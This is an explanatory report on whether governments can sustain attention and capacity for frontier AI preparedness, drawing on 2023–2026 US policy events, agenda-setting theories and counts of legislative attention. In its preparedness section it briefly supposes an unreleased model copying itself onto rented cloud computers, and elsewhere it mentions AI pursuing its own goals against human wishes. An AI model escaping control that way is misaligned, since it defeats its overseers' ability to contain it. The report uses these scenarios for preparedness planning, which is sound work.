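# Whether governments can sustain attention and action on preparing for advanced AI

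## What sustained preparedness means and how it can be observed

Preparedness for advanced AI is the ability, built in advance, to detect, limit and respond to serious harm from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These harms include cyberattacks on hospitals and banks, help with biological weapons, and developers losing control of their systems. Companies do part of this work, but only a state can do other parts, such as compelling a firm to hand over information or declaring an emergency.

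Preparation helps only if it is in place before an emergency, but interest usually peaks afterwards. In August 2026 Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing to add rules on containing AI models to a pending bill, prompted by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Governments have also reacted late in other fields. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) cites work by the London institute Chatham House on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19. In each case officials built their response networks during the crisis. A government that wants a working team when an AI emergency begins has to fund it in years when few voters or ministers are asking for one.

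### Attention, commitment and capacity

Attention is the time and notice that officials, legislators, media or the public give an issue. Researchers measure it by counting hearings, mentions and articles. A formal commitment is a promise or instruction on the record, such as a signed declaration, a published plan, an executive order or a statute. Capacity means staff, money, legal powers and tested procedures that someone could use tomorrow. Preparedness consists of capacity, so attention and commitments help only so far as they produce or protect it. Follow-through, the share of a commitment that a government carries out, measures whether they have done so.

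A government can have any one of these without the others, as Washington showed in 2026. The House showed attention by moving eleven AI bills through committee over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached the floor, let alone become law (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A June executive order showed commitment without assured capacity. It told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days but provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically asked for any for the following year (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The federal centre that tests frontier models had capacity, with a budget of up to $10 million, but it lacked a lasting commitment because no law established it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

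### What preparedness consists of, and the traces it leaves

Mengesha and colleagues suggest imagining that an unreleased frontier model copies itself onto rented cloud computers tonight. They then ask who would notice, which agency would be responsible, whom it would consult, and what legal power would let it cut off the computing. A government can answer these questions, or discover that it has no answer, without estimating how likely the scenario is. The paper defines a capability as an action a government can apply to a target, such as containing a deployed model, and lists 65 of them, most under six headings.

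| Component | What has to exist | Trace an outsider can look for | What the trace can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | People and computers able to measure dangerous abilities | Published evaluations of named models; a budget line for the testing body | Test rules or results that stay secret |
| Incident reporting | A duty to report, and an office able to act on reports | The statute; counts of reports and follow-up action | An inbox with no expertise behind it |
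| Response plans | A lead agency and agreed steps for each kind of crisis | A published plan; exercise reports and later corrections | A plan nobody has rehearsed |
| Legal powers | Authority to demand information, stop a release or cut off computing | The text of the law; enforcement decisions | Powers that a successor can revoke in a day |
| Secure communication with developers | Named contacts, protected channels, cleared staff | Signed agreements; joint warnings; companies' part in exercises | Agreements that leave out some developers |
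| Trained staff | Specialists in post, with pay and hiring rules that keep them | Headcount, vacancies, special hiring authority | Posts filled by people without the skills |

The largest attempt to collect such traces is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written mainly by researchers at Beijing institutions. They searched public records in 24 countries for evidence on 22 indicators, up to the end of August 2026. Their coding rules state that "adoption of a rule is not equivalent to implementation", so an indicator about implementation requires a record of an exercise, an enforcement decision or a response to a real incident. Governments had got furthest with the parts of preparedness that consist mostly of documents. About two-thirds of the countries had "relatively stable arrangements" for setting standards, and a similar share had them for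 monitoring risks. The share was around 40% for responding to incidents and learning from them, about a quarter for incident reporting, and about a fifth for controls on how developers and users deploy risky systems.

There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The researchers recorded a "no" wherever they found no public evidence, and they warn that the arrangement may still exist. Secure channels to developers, for instance, could easily exist without public evidence. Some grades are also easier to get than they sound. A country can get the second-highest grade for resources and implementation without a published AI governance budget if it has a permanent body, binding rules for its own use of AI and, for example, a training course for civil servants. Finally, one year of data cannot show whether any of this lasts, though the programme plans to repeat the assessment annually.

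Individual traces of preparedness can also mislead. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders cannot check the commitment. California, New York and the European Union have written incident reporting into law, but "reporting is not response", as The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI emergencies, puts it. No US federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. Australia committed in December 2025 to handling AI incidents within its general crisis framework, but The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) warned that without a tailored approach the country could fall back on arrangements designed for cyber crises.

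Adding up components can also overstate a government's preparedness. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, so a state with half of them might have nothing useful. The number is an illustration, because the team did the rating itself, with at most two ratings per capability. Whatever the exact number, an agency that learns of a runaway model can do little about it without power over the data centre where the model runs.

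### Turning points, 2023 to 2026

Governments took up frontier AI in earnest in the autumn of 2023. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety on 30 October, and days later 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The next month, the summit series continued in Paris as the "AI Action Summit", where Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, takes this change of mood as the best illustration of how far official interest can swing. China, by contrast, included AI security among the risks covered by its national emergency plan of February 2025, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) describe in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

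American attention came back in 2026. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve urgently met bank chiefs on 7 April about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, and hacking incidents involving AI models followed over the summer. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that Trump signed another order on 29 September making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, while technology executives signed a separate accord. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress by 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous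 models, but none had passed. By then the SI Force, a White House body, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### Orders, statutes and budgets

Whether any of this lasts depends partly on its legal form. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, so a president can issue one quickly and the next president can cancel it just as quickly. Biden's order on AI lasted under fifteen months. An order also cannot create new funding. The June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), applies "subject to the availability of appropriations", and it states that its section on frontier models must not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service lists nine tasks under the order. Eight had deadlines of 30 or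 60 days, the last on 1 August 2026, and the ninth, on prosecuting AI-assisted crime, had no deadline.

A body has a statutory footing when a statute, meaning an act of the legislature, sets it up and defines its duties. A president or minister cannot lawfully abolish such a body without another act. Some statutes carry a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A body without a statutory footing is easier to close or redirect. In November 2026 an Associated Press story, published by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), disclosed that officials at the US testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. Support for protecting the centre comes from more than one party. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank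 close to the Trump administration, urged Congress to authorise the centre to guard its mission against political turnover.

Putting a programme into law does not guarantee its funding. In the United States, an authorisation law permits a programme and often names a sum, but a separate appropriation law supplies the money, normally for a single fiscal year beginning on 1 October. For example, Roll Call reported that the House Science Committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill to put the testing centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. Even if the bill had become law that day, the centre would still have had only what Congress had appropriated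 for 2026, up to $10 million, and Congress would have had to vote on the actual amount for each later year.

Parliamentary systems divide control over funding and organization differently from the United States. In Britain, the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at a time, Parliament approves the spending annually, and a minister can usually open or close a unit inside a department without legislation. Funding is steadier than in the United States, but a unit may be no more likely to last.

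### A test for five and ten years

A government's preparedness can reasonably be called sustained if, over five years, its capacity lasts through at least one change of political leadership and at least one year in which hearings and headlines about AI risk fall well below their peak. An office's continued existence is not enough, so funding after inflation should be no lower than in the peak year, the main technical posts should be filled, the legal duties should still be in force, and officials should have run exercises and published what they fixed as a result. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, and a country that hosts frontier developers and their data centres needs more capacity than one that does not.

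Ten years is a harder test because a programme can survive that long and still become outdated. In the mid-2000s the US government wrote 15 planning scenarios for national emergencies, 12 of them about terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these scenarios continued to shape the official list of needed capabilities long after the threats had changed. AI changes faster than those threats did, so a testing body that still ran its 2026 tests in 2033 would have failed, even if its budget were secure.

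Outright abolition is the easiest failure to see. Detecting less visible failures requires the traces in the table. Funding may rise after each incident and fall before the next, an institute may keep its name but lose its specialists, or laws may accumulate without enforcement or rehearsals. No government's effort on frontier AI can pass or fail the five-year test yet, since the earliest began in autumn 2023. Until late 2028, the evidence has to come from partial records of these efforts and from preparedness for older hazards.

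### When fading attention might be right

There is a reasonable case that governments should sometimes pay less attention to preparing for advanced AI. If officials overrated the danger in 2023, the turn towards growth in 2025 was a correction, and a programme built to outlast it would keep wasting money. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) argued that governments can favour innovation without dropping preparation. Even so, favouring innovation means that every precaution has to be justified against other priorities.

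The record should show whether a government scaled back its preparations for good reason or out of neglect. Officials with good reason can point to the evidence that changed their minds, such as test results that levelled off or lower forecasts of harm, and they would probably keep cheap monitoring while cutting expensive measures. Neglectful cuts follow an election or a rival crisis, without a new assessment of the risk, and often remove the tools that would show whether the cuts were wise.

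By that standard, the American retreat of early 2025 looks more like neglect. Whittlestone suggests that the wider loss of interest came from changes of government, competing priorities and a sharper sense of international competition, none of which is new information about the danger. Meanwhile, technical evidence of the danger was increasing. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and that evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks grew.

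A defender of the retreat could answer that the damage in 2025 was still modest, and that waiting does little harm if a government can build what it needs once the danger is plain. Much of the disagreement is about whether governments can do that. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, the raters judged that 12 of 13 capabilities would generally need to be prepared in advance. They thought existing institutions could improvise better against biological and cyber threats than against a loss of control over AI. Because one small team's ratings of 13 capabilities cannot settle the question, it would take something like unannounced exercises, which could show how much a government manages to improvise in the days it would really have.

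## Theories of why political attention rises and fades

In early 2025, American officials turned away from the risks of frontier AI while technical evidence of the danger was growing. Political scientists have studied such mismatches for half a century and disagree about the cause. A theory is most useful to someone planning for AI if it predicts when interest will drop. Most of the theories do this poorly, though several give some indication of what will remain afterwards.

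### Downs and the issue-attention cycle

The best-known account comes from the economist Anthony Downs. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that most perceived crises in American domestic life reflect a cycle of rising interest and then boredom, more than any change in real conditions. The cycle has five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage a bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has barely noticed.
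2. Alarmed discovery follows, often after dramatic events, together with confidence that society can fix the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, both in money and in sacrifices by groups that benefit from the way things are.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some avoid a subject they find threatening, and others get bored. Usually a newer issue is attracting alarm of its own by then.
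5. In the post-problem stage the issue gets little attention, with occasional revivals.

In Downs's account, attention fades mainly because people realise what they would have to give up to solve the problem. His example was the car, which causes smog and congestion but gives millions of people a mobility they value. Rules that hold back a dangerous AI model also hold back products and investment, and governments seem to have noticed this at the Paris summit of February 2025. Downs's theory fits this case only loosely, though, because he was describing the public, while Whittlestone's explanations for the shift, such as changes of government and sharper international competition, are mostly about officials.

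Downs was less gloomy about the institutions and programmes founded when attention peaks, writing that they "almost always persist" and often have some effect after the public has moved on. The example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up during the 1960s "War on Poverty" and still operating in 1972. But Congress replaced it in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981, although some of its programmes, such as Head Start for young children, continued in other departments. Even this example therefore supports only the weaker claim that some of an institution's work can continue after the institution is abolished.

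There is better evidence on when governments set up organisations. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood, in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), found that organisational activity in government peaked during or immediately after the height of public concern. Britain fits this pattern, since it founded its AI institute in the same month as the Bletchley summit. If the pattern holds, a government that waits until concern fades to set up a testing body will probably not set one up.

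The cycle is a weak forecasting tool. Downs held that its stages almost always come in the same order but vary in length, and he gave no way to predict how long each would last. An observer could classify the American alarm of 2026 as a brief revival in the post-problem stage or as a new round of alarmed discovery, and the theory offers no way to decide between them. Its one testable prediction is that interest falls after people learn the cost of acting, not before.

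### Whether AI fits Downs's conditions

Downs expected only some problems to go through the cycle, generally those with three features. Most people do not suffer from the problem (sufferers are usually under 15% of the population), the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not exciting, or no longer is.

AI meets the first condition for now, since serious harm from frontier models has reached few people directly. That could change quickly, because a loss of control or an engineered pandemic could threaten everyone. AI easily meets the second condition, since developers and their investors profit from rapid progress and a very large number of users like the products.

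The third condition is the doubtful one. Downs pointed out that interest in the problems behind the 1960s riots fell sharply once the riots stopped, or at least once television covered them less. The political scientist Danny Hayes, quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012), similarly said that after shootings journalists move on to fresher stories unless new events keep drawing them back. AI keeps producing new events, but a reader can follow AI news every day and learn only about products and share prices. Incidents can also become routine, as thefts of customer data from companies have. Hayes added that the media struggle to make a compelling story out of consensus. The American testing centre has support from both parties, which helps it in committee but gives reporters little to write about.

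Downs expected the environment to have a longer attention cycle than most issues, according to *All the Leaves Are Brown* in the Claremont Review of Books. His reasons included that pollution is visible and threatens nearly everyone, that rich companies are easy to blame, and that an industry would grow up around the cleanup. AI also has rich companies to blame, and it may soon have an industry too, if the outside safety auditors that frontier developers must now hire start lobbying for more auditing. But nothing about AI is as visible as smog. By Downs's reasoning, AI should probably hold attention longer than most issues, though much of that attention may have little to do with preparedness.

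### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a different explanation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) summarises as three partly independent streams. In the problem stream, a dramatic event, a worrying statistic or feedback from an existing programme leads people to see a condition as something government should deal with. In the policy stream, specialists refine solutions, and the ideas that survive are feasible, affordable and acceptable to the values of the day. The political stream consists of the national mood, interest groups and whoever is in office. A policy window is the short period when all three line up, and someone with energy and contacts, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, has to join them before it closes.

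Representative Subramanyam's effort in August 2026 is a small example. The incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was the problem, containment rules were the solution, and a bill already before Congress was the opportunity. Without a ready draft and a bill to attach it to, the same incident might have led only to a hearing.

In Kingdon's account, some windows open on a schedule, as when a law expires or a budget comes up for renewal, and elections can close them. Anyone in October 2023 could have seen that the presidential election thirteen months later put President Biden's executive order at risk, but they could not have used the theory to predict who would win. An analyst can also misuse the theory by declaring that a window was open whenever a law passed and closed whenever one failed. To avoid this, someone has to record the state of all three streams before the outcome is known.

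Schiff's own study comes closer to that than most. It examined 63 strategic AI documents that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020, coding the problems, solutions, events and statistics in each. Ethics appeared throughout the mission statements, but the overwhelming majority of the events and statistics concerned economic benefits and geopolitical rivalry. Most of the proposed solutions were traditional, such as more research funding, better access to data and a larger skilled workforce. When documents took up an ethical concern, they often justified it commercially, for example by arguing that trustworthy AI would increase consumer adoption. Nearly all the documents called for public participation, but most of their concrete recommendations named experts from industry or government.

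Drawing on Kingdon, Schiff tentatively suggests that privacy did comparatively well because it seemed to have technical fixes, whereas reducing inequality clashed with prevailing American values. He also suggests that agencies read broad ethical aims through their existing habits and tools. Preparedness could meet the same problem, since a government can mention a risk repeatedly without having a solution that any agency is ready to carry out. However, the study ends two years before ChatGPT and covers social and ethical concerns in general, so it cannot show how officials treat a model that can break into banks' computer systems.

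In Sweden, politicians were largely absent from the debate about AI. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined newspaper opinion pieces from the early 2010s onwards. Its preliminary finding was that academics steered the debate more than politicians did, and it suggested that the debate had become more concerned with risk. In Kingdon's terms, the problem stream was growing while the political stream stayed almost empty, and he would not expect much legislation under those conditions.

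### Long stability broken by bursts

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones started from budgets and laws as well as public moods. In *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* (Jones and Baumgartner 2006), they observe that most policy areas barely change most of the time, but occasionally one changes a great deal. This happens because a legislature or president can attend to only a few issues at once. Specialists in agencies, committees and industry handle the rest, making small adjustments for as long as outsiders accept their understanding of the issue. When that understanding changes, new people get involved, the issue moves up to the top of government, and each step draws in more participants. Baumgartner and Jones give the creation of Medicare in 1965 and the tobacco settlement as examples of changes too big to count as adjustments.

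They also noticed that enthusiastic attention and fearful attention can have different results. Early enthusiasm for civilian nuclear power in the United States produced institutions that promoted the industry, and critics broke up that arrangement years later. A surge of attention to AI therefore might not build preparedness. The enthusiasm for growth in 2025 could leave behind subsidies and offices whose staff will resist the next wave of alarm.

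The theory predicts that, over many years, budgets will show many tiny changes, a few enormous ones, and fewer moderate ones than if governments adjusted smoothly to new information. For AI, this implies that a testing body's funding will stay roughly flat for years and then jump or collapse. The sums discussed for the US centre in 2026 varied widely, and the largest was at least ten times its existing budget. Steady annual growth in many countries would count against the theory, but checking this takes decades of budget data. The theory also cannot predict the year of the next large change.

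If Baumgartner and Jones are right, the details of a rushed law deserve more care than they usually get, because what officials decide during a burst of attention, mistakes included, may stay in place for a long time.

### Birkland on which events matter

All of these accounts rely on dramatic events, and Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), asked which ones affect the political agenda. Birkland defines a potential focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, the harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. Calling the event "potential" lets researchers identify it by its features before they know whether politicians responded, so they don't label something a focusing event merely because a law followed.

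Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the response depended heavily on who had organised beforehand. A community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to argue for prevention. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in 1989, environmental groups helped end more than a decade of deadlock over oil spill legislation.

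AI events meet Birkland's definition to varying degrees. Claude Mythos revealed the possibility of greater harm in April 2026, but there was no local disaster to film, and officials and bank chiefs discussed it in urgent private meetings. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws on Birkland's work, examines public discourse about the release of ChatGPT. That release was a product launch that caused no sudden harm, so an event can evidently start a large debate about AI without meeting Birkland's criteria.

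Birkland's approach gives the most practical forecast of the four, but only for what follows an incident. It cannot predict when an incident will happen or how long interest will last. AI already has researchers and campaigners with proposals ready, much as earthquakes did, but it also has organised opponents. An incident should therefore lead to serious but contested debate about prevention.

### Costs now, benefits in someone else's term

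Officials have a reason to neglect preparation even when interest in the issue hasn't faded. They pay for it now, and the benefit usually arrives after they have left office.

An invented example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose a country faces a 2% chance of an AI disaster each year, independent of other years, and its leaders serve four-year terms. The chance of at least one disaster over fifty years is about 64%, so the country will probably need to be prepared at some point. But leaders who fund the preparation have about a 92% chance (0.98⁴) of finishing a given term without a disaster that would show its value.

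At a 20% yearly chance, 59% of four-year terms contain a disaster. The theory therefore predicts that officials will neglect a risk less if they believe it is near, whether or not they are right. Delay weakens this effect. If a response team takes two years to build, the official who started it can benefit only if a disaster happens in the second half of the term. The chance of that is 36% at the higher risk and about 4% at the lower one. Even then, the official may get little credit, because if preparation halves the damage, voters see only the half that happened.

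*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a formal model in which governments spend too little on prevention even though voters are fully rational. Politicians in the model know their own motives, but voters do not. Voters are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for voters, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish one who spent more. They do so because they mistrust government. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) describes voters in this kind of research as expecting government to spend prevention money corruptly or inefficiently.

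A simpler example than the model, again with invented numbers, shows why such a voter can be reasonable. Suppose one politician in five wants to divert public money. These politicians propose a large prevention budget 90% of the time, because it gives them something to divert, while honest ones propose it 30% of the time. A voter who sees a large budget should then raise the probability that the incumbent is dishonest from 20% to 43%. Honest politicians who foresee this will propose large budgets less often. If they do so only 10% of the time, the probability rises to 69%, so their caution makes the next honest proposal look even more suspicious.

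AI preparedness seems especially exposed to this trap, since few voters can judge what a testing team achieves and governments keep some of the work secret. Outsiders can't tell, for example, whether the unreleased White House testing framework is careful or empty. One way out is to leave less room for abuse. In a laboratory game run by Talbot Andrews and colleagues, people paid less for prevention when leaders could profit from exaggerating its cost. Andrews suspects that voters would trust spending more if officials committed the money to a stated plan in advance, according to UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* (2022).

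The model's assumptions about voters are disputed, because Gilens and colleagues found strong support for prevention in national surveys. Unlike Downs's theory, the model predicts constant neglect, and the incentives it describes cannot by themselves produce a rise and fall in attention. It can account for 2026 only if officials changed their minds about how near the danger was. The urgent meeting with bank chiefs in April suggests that some of them did.

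### Was the ChatGPT window too small?

Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the German think tank KIRA, applied these ideas most directly to AI safety policy. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, December 2024), he argued that ChatGPT had opened a policy window and that safety advocates had tried to push too much through it. California's SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier developers, had failed and left behind an organised opposition. Biden's executive order on AI was in peril. The European Union had passed its AI Act but had used up a lot of goodwill doing so. Britain looked like the only exception, as its new Labour government seemed to be keeping most of its predecessor's commitments.

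Leicht blamed the trouble on politicisation and on attempts to regulate technology that does not yet exist. Rules for future technology create paperwork and delay immediately, but they don't noticeably improve anyone's life in the near term. This is the same incentive problem, but it involves companies as well as voters. Advocates also had to describe dangers vividly to win support, and they lost credibility when those scenarios did not happen on schedule. Leicht thought this had already happened with AI-assisted pathogens.

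AI safety became politicised through its advocates' allies as well as their opponents. European safety advocates sided with a broad coalition to save the AI Act at the last minute. The coalition's other demands were unpopular with industry and right-wing parties, and Leicht expected safety advocates to remain associated with it. In California, the fight over SB 1047 united critics who mostly kept up their opposition even after the bill's backers made substantial concessions.

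Leicht thinks it would have been better to use the window to focus on the AI safety institutes, which attracted little opposition, by funding them and writing them into law. Their expertise would then have influence when the next window opened.

Some of Leicht's argument has held up well after two years. Trump rescinded Biden's order within seven weeks of the article. The British and American institutes both survived under new names, and the unanimous committee vote for the American one suggests that such bodies still attract little opposition. The American institute still had no statute of its own, the protection Leicht wanted advocates to seek first. Leicht's expectation that medium-sized harms would raise awareness without much help from campaigners also looks sound after the incidents of 2026.

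The argument about credibility has held up less well. Several companies added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 after running their own tests, which makes the early warnings look premature rather than false.

Leicht also expected the opposition to be more effective the next time California tried, but the state enacted a narrower frontier AI law in September 2025. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, he asked a group of experts to study the subject, and the bill's author drew on their report for the new one. This fits Kingdon's account, in which specialists soften a rejected proposal until it becomes acceptable. The defeat helped produce a law that could pass, which is a fair objection to the claim that advocates spent their effort too early. The outcome was also a partial success for the opponents, since the new law requires much less of developers.

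The central claim is hard to settle because no one can observe what would have happened if advocates had worked only on institutes in 2023. Leicht doubted that the early campaigns had much improved the odds of comprehensive safety legislation by about 2028, and by early December 2026 Congress had passed no such legislation.

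## Measurements of attention to AI, 2016 to 2026

Attention to AI in general stayed high in 2025, even as many governments turned away from its risks. After the surge of 2023, the usual counts show only a modest decline in some places and growth in others, rather than the slump a reader of Downs might have expected. Those counts cover AI of every kind, from deepfakes to flood forecasting, so they can stay level while interest in severe harm collapses, or fall while that interest stays level.

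### Legislatures and hearings

The broadest series come from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's HAI institute. The *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2017 and 18 in 2022. The number rose to 131 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was 102 in 2025, which is 22% below the 2023 figure but more than five times the 2022 figure.

Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* says Congress paid little attention to AI between the Senate's closed-door briefings of 2023–24 and the arrival of Claude Mythos. The witness counts don't support this for Congress as a whole, but it may be truer of the Senate. House committees have called more witnesses than Senate committees on most AI subjects. On finance and economic policy, for example, the House heard 36 witnesses between 2017 and 2025 and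 the Senate heard 3.

The longest count of AI mentions in legislatures worldwide was still rising when it ended in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counts the legislative sessions that mentioned AI in 75 countries and territories. The number rose by 21% in 2024, to more than nine times its 2016 level. The UK Parliament had 710 such sessions from 2016 to 2024, second only to Spain's 1,200. That is about 79 a year, but the total doesn't show whether British debate peaked around the Bletchley summit. The policy chapter of the 2026 edition has no such count, so the series ends just before the turn towards growth in 2025.

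| Measure | 2023 | Latest figure | What one unit is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress | 131 | 102 (2025) | One person testifying, on any AI subject |
| Legislative sessions mentioning AI, 75 countries and territories | 1,557 | 1,889 (2024) | One session that used the phrase at least once |
| AI bills proposed in Congress | 171 | 221 (2024) | One bill, whatever its chances |
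| US federal AI regulations | 25 | 58 (2025) | One federal rule or order containing the phrase |
| AI laws passed by US states | 49 | 150 (2025) | One enacted law containing the phrase |

National legislatures across 116 countries and territories passed a record number of AI-related laws in 2022, although ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. They passed 30 in 2023 and 40 in 2024. Comparing editions of the AI Index can mislead because its method has changed. The 2025 edition counted 27 national AI laws in the United States for 2016 to 2024, while the 2026 edition, using the new method, counted 25 for a period one year longer.

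A mention is weak evidence that AI is a priority, because a session in which one member used the phrase once counts as much as a full day's debate. Most bills are weak evidence too, since Congress passed only four of its AI bills in 2024. Attention can also rise while capacity shrinks. Mentions reached a record in 2024, but in August of that year Britain's new government cancelled £1.3 billion that its predecessor had promised for computing projects, including £500 million for AI research.

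Hearings can reveal whether an agency has staff and legal powers, though they do not add either, and what they reveal depends on who testifies. Between the Congress of 2017–18 and the one that began in 2025, industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% to 37%, while government's share fell from 35% to 10%. Legislators have therefore had fewer chances to ask officials whether anyone could respond to an AI emergency.

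### Attention to severe risks

Stanford HAI sorts the hearing witnesses into twelve subjects, including energy, privacy and national security. It has no separate subject for loss of control or mass harm, so those topics fall under broader headings.

Classifying congressional hearings by title can miss members' concerns about losing control of AI. A researcher coding titles would have filed a June 2025 House hearing, "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", under competition with China. But the senior Democrat opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and warning of a rogue AI army, according to *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the blogger Zvi. Another Democrat, Jill Tokuda, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and the Republican Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members, according to Transformer's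 *Washington is waking up to AGI*. The hearing took place a year before the incidents of 2026, while official policy was moving firmly away from such concerns.

A more direct approach is to count the politicians who discuss the subject. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used one language model to search for public statements by every member of Congress and another to score them. It found that about 20 of the 535 members took artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Some of the 20, such as the Republicans Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, worried only about losing the race to China. The post warned that the scoring was subjective and noisy. By the middle of 2026, advocates who track such statements counted 40 members who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. The two counts use different definitions,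 so comparing them does not show how fast the number grew, but both include fewer than one in ten members.

Official documents show a similar pattern. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 proposed and enacted federal documents on AI that were last active between January 2020 and January 2026. They used a language model to score how fully each document covered 24 kinds of risk. Nearly half (332) addressed security weaknesses in AI systems, and 251 addressed the dangers of a competitive race. Only 123 addressed AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at developing weapons, and 38 addressed AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes. Ten of those 38 described countermeasures in any detail.

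Hung and colleagues also compared the documents with 272 experts' ratings of how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy were to each risk. They measured the gap by converting the experts' rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracting the share of documents on that risk that mentioned the sector. For example, experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud and manipulation, which is about 1 on this scale, but only 20% of the documents on that risk mentioned finance, so the gap was about 0.8. Finance had the widest gap overall, and both finance and health care were near the top after adjusting for how detailed the documents were. Public administration had one of the smallest gaps.

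The ranking of sectors is more informative than the size of any gap, because no sector will appear in every document, so most gaps are positive. The archive also leaves out general banking and medical law, which may already cover some of the danger. A two-line proposal counts as much as a major executive order.

The same researchers report that several legislative measures took more than a year to get from proposal to enactment, and the slowest took 664 days. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5. The researchers give examples of long delays but no average, and none of the examples was an emergency measure. The 664-day measure was a section on research fellowships in flood forecasting, and another, which took 445 days, set up AI training for government purchasing officials. Congress might move faster on something it thought urgent, but the documents contain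 no evidence either way.

### Whether politicians follow the public

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) tested whether public discussion of AI drove official attention to it from 2017 to 2019. If it does, keeping voters interested should keep governments interested. The study used about 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. The newspaper count is a rare measure of media coverage, though it ends three years before ChatGPT was released.

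Interest in AI was growing among all three groups, and two growing series will look connected even if neither affects the other. Schiff therefore used ARIMA models, which account for a series' own trend and momentum, and checked whether the remaining ups and downs coincided week by week. When messages from the public rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more messages than their weekly average of 6.7, an increase of 22%. When messages from Congress rose by a similar amount, the public posted only 2.4% more, so the influence seemed to run mainly from the public to politicians.

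A second method, vector autoregression, modeled the public, Congress and the newspaper together to test whether each group's activity predicted the others' over the following weeks. The results were consistent with those of the first method. Public messages accounted for 9–10% of the variation in attention from Congress.

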